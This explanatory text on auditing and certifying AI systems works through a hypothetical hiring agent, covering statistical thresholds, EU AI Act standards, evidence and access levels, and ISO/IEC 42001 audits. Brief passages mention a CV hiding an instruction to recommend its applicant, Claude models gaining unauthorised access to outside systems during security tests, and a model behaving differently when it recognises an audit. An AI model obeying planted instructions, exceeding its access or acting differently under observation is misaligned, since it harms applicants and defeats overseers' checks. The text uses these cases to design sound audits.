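The rule that ignores the interval is simple but often wrong in a sample this small. It would fail an agent that truly recommends 30 per cent of both groups about one time in eight, and pass an agent with true rates of 30 and 22 per cent about one time in three.

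The lenient rule favours the firm when the result is uncertain. In this sample, the agent could recommend only 15 of the 100 people in group B, half the rate for group A, and still pass. The rule also gives the firm a reason to collect little data, because a small sample produces a wide interval. Under the strict rule, which favours applicants, a small sample makes it harder for the agent to pass. With 200 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, the agent would fail even if it recommended exactly 30 per cent of each group, since the interval would start at 0.69.

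The decision rule therefore determines who bears the cost of uncertainty, and the scheme owner has to fix it together with the sample size before anyone sees results. A testable version of the criterion could read:

> A person outside the development team randomly draws 750 of last year's applications for shop jobs from each group. Version 4.2 processes each application once. It passes if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is at least 0.8. Nobody adds or removes applications after seeing the result.

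If the agent truly recommends 30 per cent of both groups, it passes this test about four times in five. Without the ban on adding applications, a firm could keep sampling until it got a favourable result. The criterion should also list every comparison in advance, since an even-handed agent is more likely to fail by chance when the auditor compares ten groups instead of two.

### Who may set the threshold

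An auditor can use statistics to test whether an agent meets a threshold of 0.8, but not to decide whether 0.8 is the right threshold. The figure comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but they made allowances for small samples and for smaller differences that still mattered. The threshold was a rule of thumb for enforcement, and a ratio of 0.81 did not prove that an employer had treated people fairly.

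European Union equality law sets no minimum selection ratio, and courts judge indirect discrimination case by case. New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish selection ratios but sets no minimum either. In both places, a scheme owner who writes a minimum of 0.8 into a hiring scheme is setting a threshold that the legislature has not set.

A legislature or an equality authority has the best claim to set the threshold, because it answers to the applicants as well as to the firm and its customers. The firm has an interest in a low threshold, and the certification body has no mandate to set one. A scheme owner can reasonably go beyond a legal minimum if it publishes its reasons. Where the law sets no number, European scheme owners tend to look to technical standards.

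### The European standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together national standards bodies, to write standards to support the AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it benefit from a legal "presumption of conformity". The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

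The quality-management standard is the first to get this far. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in October 2025, covers these subjects:

| Part of the draft | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Identifying legal requirements; scope; compliance strategy; documentation |
| Management responsibility | Quality policy; roles and authority |
| Planning and support | Quality objectives; resources; competence; communication |
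| Product realisation | Risks; life-cycle stages; design; verification and validation; data; environmental sustainability |
| Operation and control | Monitoring; suppliers; changes; serious incidents; nonconformities |
| Performance evaluation | Reviews; improvement; planning of changes |

One annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, and other annexes compare the draft with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. The draft also defines validation as checking that the requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. An auditor could use that definition to ask why the hiring firm's specification ignored career breaks.

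These are mostly process criteria. They can require the hiring firm to test for bias, control its model supplier and document its decisions, but a quality-management standard for every sector should not set a minimum selection ratio.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the draft as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision made it applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects the standard especially with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. A firm that follows it therefore still has to show by other means that its system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and data.

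Most of the other standards are unfinished. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as under development. The bias standard, prEN 18283, has a draft dated November 2026, according to DIN (2026).

Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had planned to finish by August 2025. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith attributes the delay partly to the scale of the work, which involves hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and partly to disputes over working methods, participation and governance. Some experts wanted to meet the legal deadline, while others prioritised technical quality and broad consensus.

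In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and how a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition. The organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

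The enquiry on prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a trade-union publication, reported in February that the draft had failed to obtain the required level of approval. Adoption followed in July.

The European Union's legislature moved the deadline instead, citing the late standards among its reasons in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to standard-setting in general. It wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four and clarify when "common specifications" can stand in for missing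 standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Private committees and public rights

Critics object that this system lets private bodies settle questions of rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but the people who write them are not elected. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the AI Act, treats feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights as limits of standardisation. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, has a section on whether standards will determine when AI is too biased.

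Secrecy makes the objection more serious. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). In April 2026 the Ombudswoman called a meeting to explore whether the Commission has the legal means to demand more openness (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

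Defenders of the system reply that public authorities keep control before and after a standard is written. The Commission requests each standard, and it told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished text before citing it. Firms may meet the law in other ways, and the presumption of conformity does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under equality law. The committees also include people from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and trade unions and equality bodies could comment on the draft.

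This reply is fairly convincing for EN 18286, which mainly governs how a provider organises its work. It is weaker for the bias standard, whose scope, according to DIN, includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The hiring firm and the retailer could therefore strongly influence which bias counts. If the committee instead set a ratio of 0.8, experts whose names the public cannot look up would have made the choice. Publishing names and minutes would let outsiders see who argued for what, but would not give the committee a mandate to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. It would be better for legislators or equality authorities to set the minimum and for the committee to specify how to measure it.

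## Gathering evidence that the criteria are met

When a criterion specifies a sample, a version and a threshold, the auditor knows what evidence to collect. Many criteria are less precise. To show that it meets the criterion "the firm reviews every change to the agent before release", the hiring firm could offer a written procedure, a folder of signed forms, an engineer's account of the last review, or an invitation to watch the next one. Watching a review shows the auditor what staff did on at least one occasion, whereas the written procedure shows only what the firm intended.

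### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence about how the agent behaves.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management has decided that a recruiter must look at doubtful rejections | Whether anybody follows the rule |
| Record | Somebody completed a form for a particular case | Whether the review happened as the form describes |
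| Interview | A member of staff knows the work and can explain it | Whether colleagues work the same way |
| Observed work | Staff can follow the procedure and did so that day | What they do when no auditor is present |
| Log | The software sent a given application to a recruiter at a given time | Events that the software did not log or the firm did not hand over |
| Code and data | The rule exists in the software, or the test data includes career breaks | How the complete agent behaves |
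| Auditor's own test | A particular version gave these results on these inputs | Other inputs and other versions |

The order reflects how hard it would be for a firm to produce the evidence without meeting the criterion. A firm can write a policy in an afternoon and fill in missing forms the week before an audit. A year of consistent logs is much harder to invent, and the firm has little influence over a test if it has never seen the inputs. The order is different for some criteria. If a scheme requires a named manager to have the authority to withdraw the agent, testing the agent can't show whether the manager has that authority, so the auditor needs to read the policy and talk to the manager.

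An auditor often learns more by following one case through several kinds of evidence than by collecting many examples of one kind. Suppose an applicant complained about a rejection. The policy requires a recruiter to read such applications, and a signed form records that a recruiter read this one. If the log shows that the recruiter had the application open for four seconds, the auditor has reason to doubt the form, and probably other forms too.

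Kim and colleagues build this kind of comparison into their method. Their assessor interviews people and collects data, source code, models and documentation, then grades the process and its outcome separately because each gives an incomplete picture. In their two trials, they interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. None of the eleven belonged to a community that the tools affected, although the method provides for such interviews. An auditor of the hiring agent could easily miss the people affected too, since rejected applicants are harder to reach than the firm's engineers.

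Interviews matter more now that AI does much of the work that records describe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. If an AI tool writes a code change, its tests and the summary for the manager, the manager's signature is poor evidence that anyone understood the change.

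Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at these companies pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves, but it does not have to explain the model's internal workings beyond what the industry understands. If nobody on the team understands a key aspect, work that depends on it stops until somebody does. Bodkin and colleagues say that an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether management processes exist but does not address this kind of understanding. The hiring firm's auditor could apply the idea with little effort by asking the engineer who approved the last change how it affected applicants with part-time experience, and checking the answer against the test results.

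An auditor who receives only some of the logs can draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

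An auditor could not have noticed the omission by reading only the first batch. The hiring firm's auditor should therefore ask how the firm selected its logs and compare the total with a count from another source. If the retailer's own system sent 9,400 applications to the agent last year and the firm's log contains 8,900, the auditor needs an explanation for the missing 500.

Code and data help an auditor check what developers say about their methods. Anisetti and colleagues inspected their malware detector's training code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and found that the hardening techniques were missing.

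### What deeper access adds

An auditor with "black-box" access can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. "White-box" access also includes the code and the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. "Grey-box" access is between the two and usually includes internal documents and some technical details.

Suppose the hiring agent recommends few applicants over 55. With outputs alone, the auditor can measure the gap and test whether changing only the dates on an application changes the recommendation. This is strong evidence about behaviour, and it may be all she needs for an outcome criterion. But she cannot tell whether the firm knew about the gap, or whether it ran ten tests and showed her the best one.

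The auditor can answer those questions from internal documents. She might find that an engineer reported the gap in May and that a manager released the agent anyway. She can also repeat a sample of the firm's own tests to check whether the firm described them accurately. The documents also help her choose her own tests, because developers usually know where their product is weak.

An auditor with access to the code might discover that a filter discards applications with long career gaps before the model processes them. A tester who saw only outputs would probably attribute these rejections to the model. The code also exposes measurement errors, such as a script that leaves incomplete applications out of the selection rates.

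With access to a model's weights, a specialist can run further experiments, such as retraining the model slightly to see whether an unwanted behaviour returns, or examining its internal activity while it reads an application. An auditor with full access still has to run tests, because nobody can tell how a large model will behave by reading its weights as an engineer reads a circuit diagram. Bodkin and colleagues quote other researchers who also say that weights can't be read this way.

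The hiring firm cannot give its auditor the weights of a model it rents from a supplier. She can inspect the firm's own software, instructions and filters, but her only evidence about the model is its outputs and whatever documents the supplier provides. If a criterion depends on the training data, she may have to report that she could not assess it. Kim and colleagues make "inadequate access" one of the four possible overall results of an assessment, which is better than treating missing evidence as a good result.

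A scheme owner should specify the access it requires. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators of AI, covers access to systems, data and documentation. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore follow AEF-1 and still lack the evidence for a method certificate.

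Firms have good reasons to worry about leaks. To address this, an auditor can work on the client's premises or on a device that the client monitors, and sign a confidentiality agreement. The auditor's tests also have to be protected, because a firm that can watch them or keep the inputs can tune the next version to pass.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, links how much access auditors get to how strong a conclusion they give. Each of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) adds to the access given at the level below.

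| Level | Duration | Main access | Conclusion it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
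| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or member of staff | The conclusion about the whole company is very likely true | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits by several independent teams | The company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

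The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that at AAL-2 the auditor no longer relies on the company's statements and draws conclusions mostly from direct evidence. Both levels can catch mistakes and negligence, but only audits at AAL-3 and above are designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and its proponents envision uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

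The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. According to the proposal's January estimates, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment started soon.

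They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The 120-person hiring firm could hardly afford even the cheapest audit, and it mostly does not face the risks the levels address, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. But its certification body could adopt the practice of stating how long the auditors worked, what they had access to and what they accepted without checking.

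A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, whatever it is. An auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are poor. A company could therefore mislead buyers by advertising the level without the findings.

### Drawing a sample of records

Auditors seldom have time to read every record. Suppose the hiring firm made 400 changes to its agent's software and instructions last year, and 20 of the change records are faulty because nobody tested the change before release. The auditor draws 20 of the 400 records at random.

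The first record is sound with probability 380/400. If it is, 379 sound records remain among 399, and so on. The probability that all 20 are sound is

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (361/381) ≈ 0.35

If a firm skipped the test in one change out of 20, an auditor who draws 20 records will see only perfect ones about 35 per cent of the time. She would need to draw 55 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty one.

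The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. If 54 of the 400 records were faulty, a draw of 20 would miss them all about 5.1 per cent of the time, and if 55 were faulty, 4.8 per cent of the time. After 20 clean records, then, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 55 are faulty, so the error rate could still be more than 13 per cent. "We sampled 20 records and found no nonconformity" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean more than that.

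These figures hold only if the 20 records are drawn at random, not if the firm's quality manager picks them. Auditors may instead choose the riskiest changes, such as a switch of model, which is often a better use of a short visit. They will probably find more faults that way, but they cannot use the result to estimate the error rate for all 400.

Sampling from the change records also cannot reveal a change that was never recorded. To find such changes, the auditor has to sample from the versions shown in the software repository or on the servers, and ask for the change record for each version sampled.

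### Showing that failures are rare

Some criteria concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the agent may disclose one applicant's data to another in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, and the auditor wants 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit. The number of tests follows in four steps:

1. If the true failure rate is p, one randomly chosen test goes well with probability 1 − p.
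2. If the tests are independent, n of them all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. An agent exactly at the limit should have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through, so 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms, n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The auditor therefore needs 2,995 tests without a single failure. A useful approximation is 3 divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure, at 95% confidence |
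|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that an agent that fails in 0.1 per cent of cases or more will pass at most one time in 20. But many good agents will not pass either. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, gets through 2,995 tests without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Allowing one failure is fairer to such agents but requires about 4,740 tests, and whoever runs the scheme has to choose between the two rules before testing starts.

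The formula also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker misses half of them, 2,995 apparent successes support a limit of 0.2 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. A program can do much of the checking for disclosed data. To find wrongful rejections, however, experienced recruiters would have to read thousands of applications and agree on who was qualified, so a limit as low as 0.1 per cent may be impossible to verify in practice.

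### Adversarial scenarios

Vendors sometimes advertise that a product has passed thousands of adversarial scenarios, which are inputs that testers design to provoke a failure. For the hiring agent, a scenario might be an application with a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. Putting the number of scenarios into the formula above would give a meaningless result.

The formula applies only to tests drawn at random from the cases the agent will meet in use, whereas testers choose adversarial scenarios for being unusual. An agent that fails 30 out of 3,000 such scenarios will not necessarily mishandle 1 per cent of real applications, since hardly any applicants hide instructions in a CV. An agent that fails none may still mishandle ordinary applications that the testers thought too uninteresting to include. Passing every test also does not establish a failure rate for future attacks,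 because attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

Large collections also tend to contain many near-copies. If a program produced the 3,000 scenarios by rewording 50 basic ones, and the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike, the auditor has only 50 independent results. Even if the 50 were a random sample of some population of attacks, finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above 5.8 per cent.

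How testers construct an attack also affects the result. Anisetti and colleagues argue that a definition of robustness must specify how testers make the hostile inputs, since otherwise two laboratories could certify different things under the same name.

Adversarial tests help find faults. A single successful attack with hidden text proves that the weakness exists, and the firm can then fix it. A random sample of 2,995 ordinary applications would probably not have contained any hidden text. A scheme for the hiring agent needs both adversarial tests and random sampling, and should report their results separately.

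### A statistical certificate for neural networks

Counting failures takes many tests when the permitted failure rate is very low. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate that gets more information from each test. The paper applies existing statistical tools to neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, and divides the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the test domain, ε (epsilon), which defines the variations in wording, format or sensor noise that the system must tolerate. Levy and Perl compare δ with a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society accepts in return for mobility. Engineers cannot derive δ, and developers should not set it for themselves. No major jurisdiction has yet set such a figure for AI.

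In the second stage, the developer tests the system against those values. The first tool, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), examines one input at a time. For a photograph in which a network has correctly recognised a pedestrian, it works like this:

1. A program makes many copies of the photograph with random disturbances that stay within ε.
2. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible answer, and the program keeps the highest score for a wrong answer.
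3. A statistical check, the Anderson–Darling test, shows whether these scores fit the bell-shaped normal distribution. If they do not, the program rescales them (a Box–Cox transformation) and checks again.
4. If the scores fit, the program uses the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed the confidence threshold that counts as a failure.

Because of the last step, RoMA can produce a very small failure probability without observing any failures. Say the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve places about one case in a billion beyond that point. (Confusingly, the paper uses δ for this threshold as well as for the acceptable failure probability.)

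The second tool, gRoMA, extends the result from one photograph to a category such as "pedestrian detected". It draws random photographs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about how far a sample average can be from the true average. The system gets the certificate if the average plus the margin is at most δ.

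An auditor can do all this without the code or weights, but does need the system's confidence scores. The main alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network has a given property. It requires the weights, and Levy and Perl put its practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than modern systems have.

Exact answers are available for very small networks, so researchers have compared RoMA's estimates with them. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact probabilities, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. In a test of random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, and the true values were 94.61 and 93.84. This is good accuracy for failure rates of a few per cent, but it is little evidence about rates of one in a billion, where an error of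 a thousandth of a percentage point would be far larger than the rate being estimated.

### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. Their value for δ comes from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. For each disturbance, they multiply the failure probability by an exposure weight, which reflects how often the disturbance occurs, and the sum of these products must not exceed δ.

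The noise is always present and has a weight of 1. The paper gives no numbers for the other two weights, but invented ones show how the budget works:

| Disturbance | Exposure weight | Failures allowed per billion hours of exposure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

If a disturbance is rare, the network may fail more often while it lasts. If a network fails the glare test, its developer knows to add images with glare to the training data.

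The case contains no measured results, such as a photograph count or a failure rate for an actual braking system, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real deployed system to future work. Their claim that the case validates the method under industrially realistic conditions is therefore too strong.

Levy and Perl write that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but give no figure for this case. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of t with an error probability of α requires at least ln(1/α) ÷ 2t² photographs. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which would take a computer processing a million a second some 73,000 years. Even for a limit of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the inequality requires about 1.5 million photographs, while simple counting requires 2,995 tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge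 that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. Tighter bounds would help, but the current method cannot support the figure in their example.

The example has two further problems. The limit applies to an hour of driving, whereas gRoMA estimates failures per disturbed photograph. To convert one into the other, an engineer would have to know how many images the brake processes in an hour and how strongly errors in successive images depend on each other. gRoMA also uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly before they are disturbed, so it leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear picture. A scheme would need a separate test for those.

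Levy and Perl describe other limits. The calculation depends on normally distributed scores, and when language models are tested on inputs with random typing errors, the scores often fail the normality check even after rescaling. The developer can then either narrow the test domain until the scores fit and declare the rest uncertified, or test every possible variation, which is rarely feasible. Random sampling can miss a small group of inputs on which the network fails badly. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, inputs outside the domain, or fairness. The tools come from academic research and have no long record in industry.

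RoMA is a poor fit for the hiring agent, which reads text and may not reveal confidence scores. Small variations are still worth testing. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after minor changes to the prompt's form. The auditor could draw real applications at random, change the layout or introduce a typing error, and count how often the recommendation changes. Each result is a pass or fail, so the auditor can use the earlier formula without assuming a bell curve.

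### Whether the tested version is the one in use

All these calculations concern the version that the auditor tested, and the retailer may be using a different one. The firm might have prepared a special copy for the audit, but an innocent difference is more likely. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters and connected databases as well as its model, and any of these can differ between a test environment and a customer's account. The retailer may have added its own instructions. A model supplier may also change what it provides without changing the product's name.

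For files that the firm controls, the auditor can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. She compares the hashes of the tested files with those of the files on the live servers. She also records every setting, the exact version identifier of the model the firm bought, and the date of the test.

An auditor cannot use a hash to check a model that runs on the supplier's computers. She can instead send the same applications through the test environment and an ordinary customer account, and compare the answers. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, and 500 random applications produce identical recommendations in both places, she can be 95 per cent confident that the two differ on fewer than 0.6 per cent of such applications. If the agent's answers vary between runs, as many agents' do, she first measures how often the tested version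 gives different answers to the same application, then checks whether answers differ clearly more often between the two environments. The result applies only to the day of the comparison, so covering later dates requires repeating the test.

Even the right version may behave differently during an audit if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to have treated the situation as a test, and to have let this influence a choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. For the hiring agent, the auditor can reduce this problem by using real applications with the names changed and sending them through a customer's account among ordinary traffic.

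## Carrying out the initial audit of an organisation

Suppose the retail chain's tender requires suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the hiring firm applies for one. The auditors will judge how the firm manages its work with AI. They will look at the agent mainly to check whether the firm followed its own rules in handling it.

Two other standards set the rules for the certification body's work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. Both standards are sold, but NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces much of their text in a checklist, the April 2026 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

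### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Their headings match those of ISO 9001 and of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, so a firm already certified to either standard can reuse many of its procedures.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example from the hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role in relation to AI, the parties with an interest in its work and the boundaries of the management system | The firm lists job applicants as an interested party, although they are not its customers |
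| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The managing director names the person who may withdraw the agent |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people, set objectives and plan changes | The firm sets a limit for wrongful rejections |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and controlled documents | Support staff take a course on handling complaints |
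| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes | The firm reassesses the agent when the supplier replaces the model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have top management review the system | An employee from another department checks a sample of releases |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities, remove their causes and keep improving | The firm changes its release procedure after a faulty update |

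Clause 6 requires both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could prevent it from meeting its objectives for AI. The impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society when customers use it as intended or misuse it. For example, it includes the harm to a parent who gets no interviews after a career break, even if nobody ever sues the firm. The organisation then uses the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment.

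Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for treating risks:

| Group | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, and regular review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people behind each system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | The process, its documentation, and effects on individuals, groups and society |
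| Life cycle | 9 | Specification, testing, release, monitoring, technical documentation and logs |
| Data | 5 | Selection, acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| Information for others | 4 | User documentation, reports of harm from outsiders, and notices of incidents |
| Use | 3 | Responsible use, and keeping to the intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Who is responsible for what |

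An organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls. It decides which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against the annex for omissions, and may add controls of its own. Most of the 38 are process criteria. The control on testing, for example, requires the organisation to define how it will test the agent but sets no minimum performance for the agent.

### Scope and statement of applicability

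On the application form, the firm states the scope it wants, its sites and staff, any relevant outsourced processes, and the name of any consultant who helped build the management system. The certification body reviews the application and either accepts it or declines it with reasons.

Firms have an incentive to choose a scope that leaves out their riskier processes. The hiring firm could ask for a certificate that covers only the team that writes its user manuals. NABCB's checklist prevents this by making the certification body responsible for ensuring that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certification body must also check how the management system deals with services that are partly outside the scope. The model supplier's training process is outside the hiring firm's scope, but the firm's risk assessment must still cover what happens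 if the supplier changes the model, suffers a breach or goes out of business.

The firm then records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or leaving out each one. Suppose it leaves out the control on the origin of data because the supplier trained the model. The auditor would probably object, because the firm collects the old applications it uses to test the agent, and she would want to know where they came from. The firm could respond by applying the control to its test data and covering the training data under the control on suppliers. A short statement may be adequate, but a buyer should read the reason for every omission.

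### How long the audit takes

The certification body works out the length of the audit mainly from the number of people whose work falls within the scope. The binding table is in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, which is not public: ISO (2025) sells it only with the rest of the standard. However, Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an American audit firm, contains a table that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are three of its eight rows, in auditor days:

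| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

A producer is responsible for the whole life cycle of a product that uses AI, from design to deployment. The hiring firm produces an agent and is also a customer for someone else's model, so the last column seems to fit it best.

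Sensiba converts part-time work into full-time equivalents. Suppose 66 of the firm's 120 employees work on the agent full time, 30 spend half their time on it, and five contractors each work two days a week. That makes 66 + 15 + 2 = 83 full-time equivalents, which require a 15-day audit. Three auditors could do it in a working week. If the firm limited the scope to development and left out sales and support, the count might drop to 40 and the audit to 11.5 days. The certificate would be cheaper, but the retailer would have no assurance about how the firm handles complaints.

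At eight hours a day, fifteen days gives the team only 120 hours for seven clauses and up to 38 controls, or less than three hours for each. Those hours include report writing but not travel, and the certification body has to add time for reviewing the correction of any nonconformities. In the table, tripling the number of people from 40 to 120 adds only four and a half days, so auditors of larger firms examine a smaller share of the work.

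A firm can combine the audit with one for another standard. According to AI Era's online overview *ISO/IEC 42001*, the AI standard leaves technical security controls to ISO/IEC 27001, which gives firms a reason to seek both certificates. The certification body may conduct the two audits together if the report clearly identifies everything that belongs to the AI management system and combining them does not reduce the quality of the audit.

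### Code or data that the firm withholds

Before the audit, the certification body must ask the firm which records it can't show because they are confidential or sensitive. ISO/IEC 42006 mentions source code, raw data and records about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without these records. If it can't, it must tell the firm that the audit will not take place until they agree on access.

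The rule leaves a good deal to judgement, and the outcome should depend on what other evidence there is. The hiring firm's case might look like this:

- **The model's weights.** The firm does not have them. The auditor can still check how it chose the supplier, what the contract says about changes and how the firm tests each new model, so the audit can go ahead.
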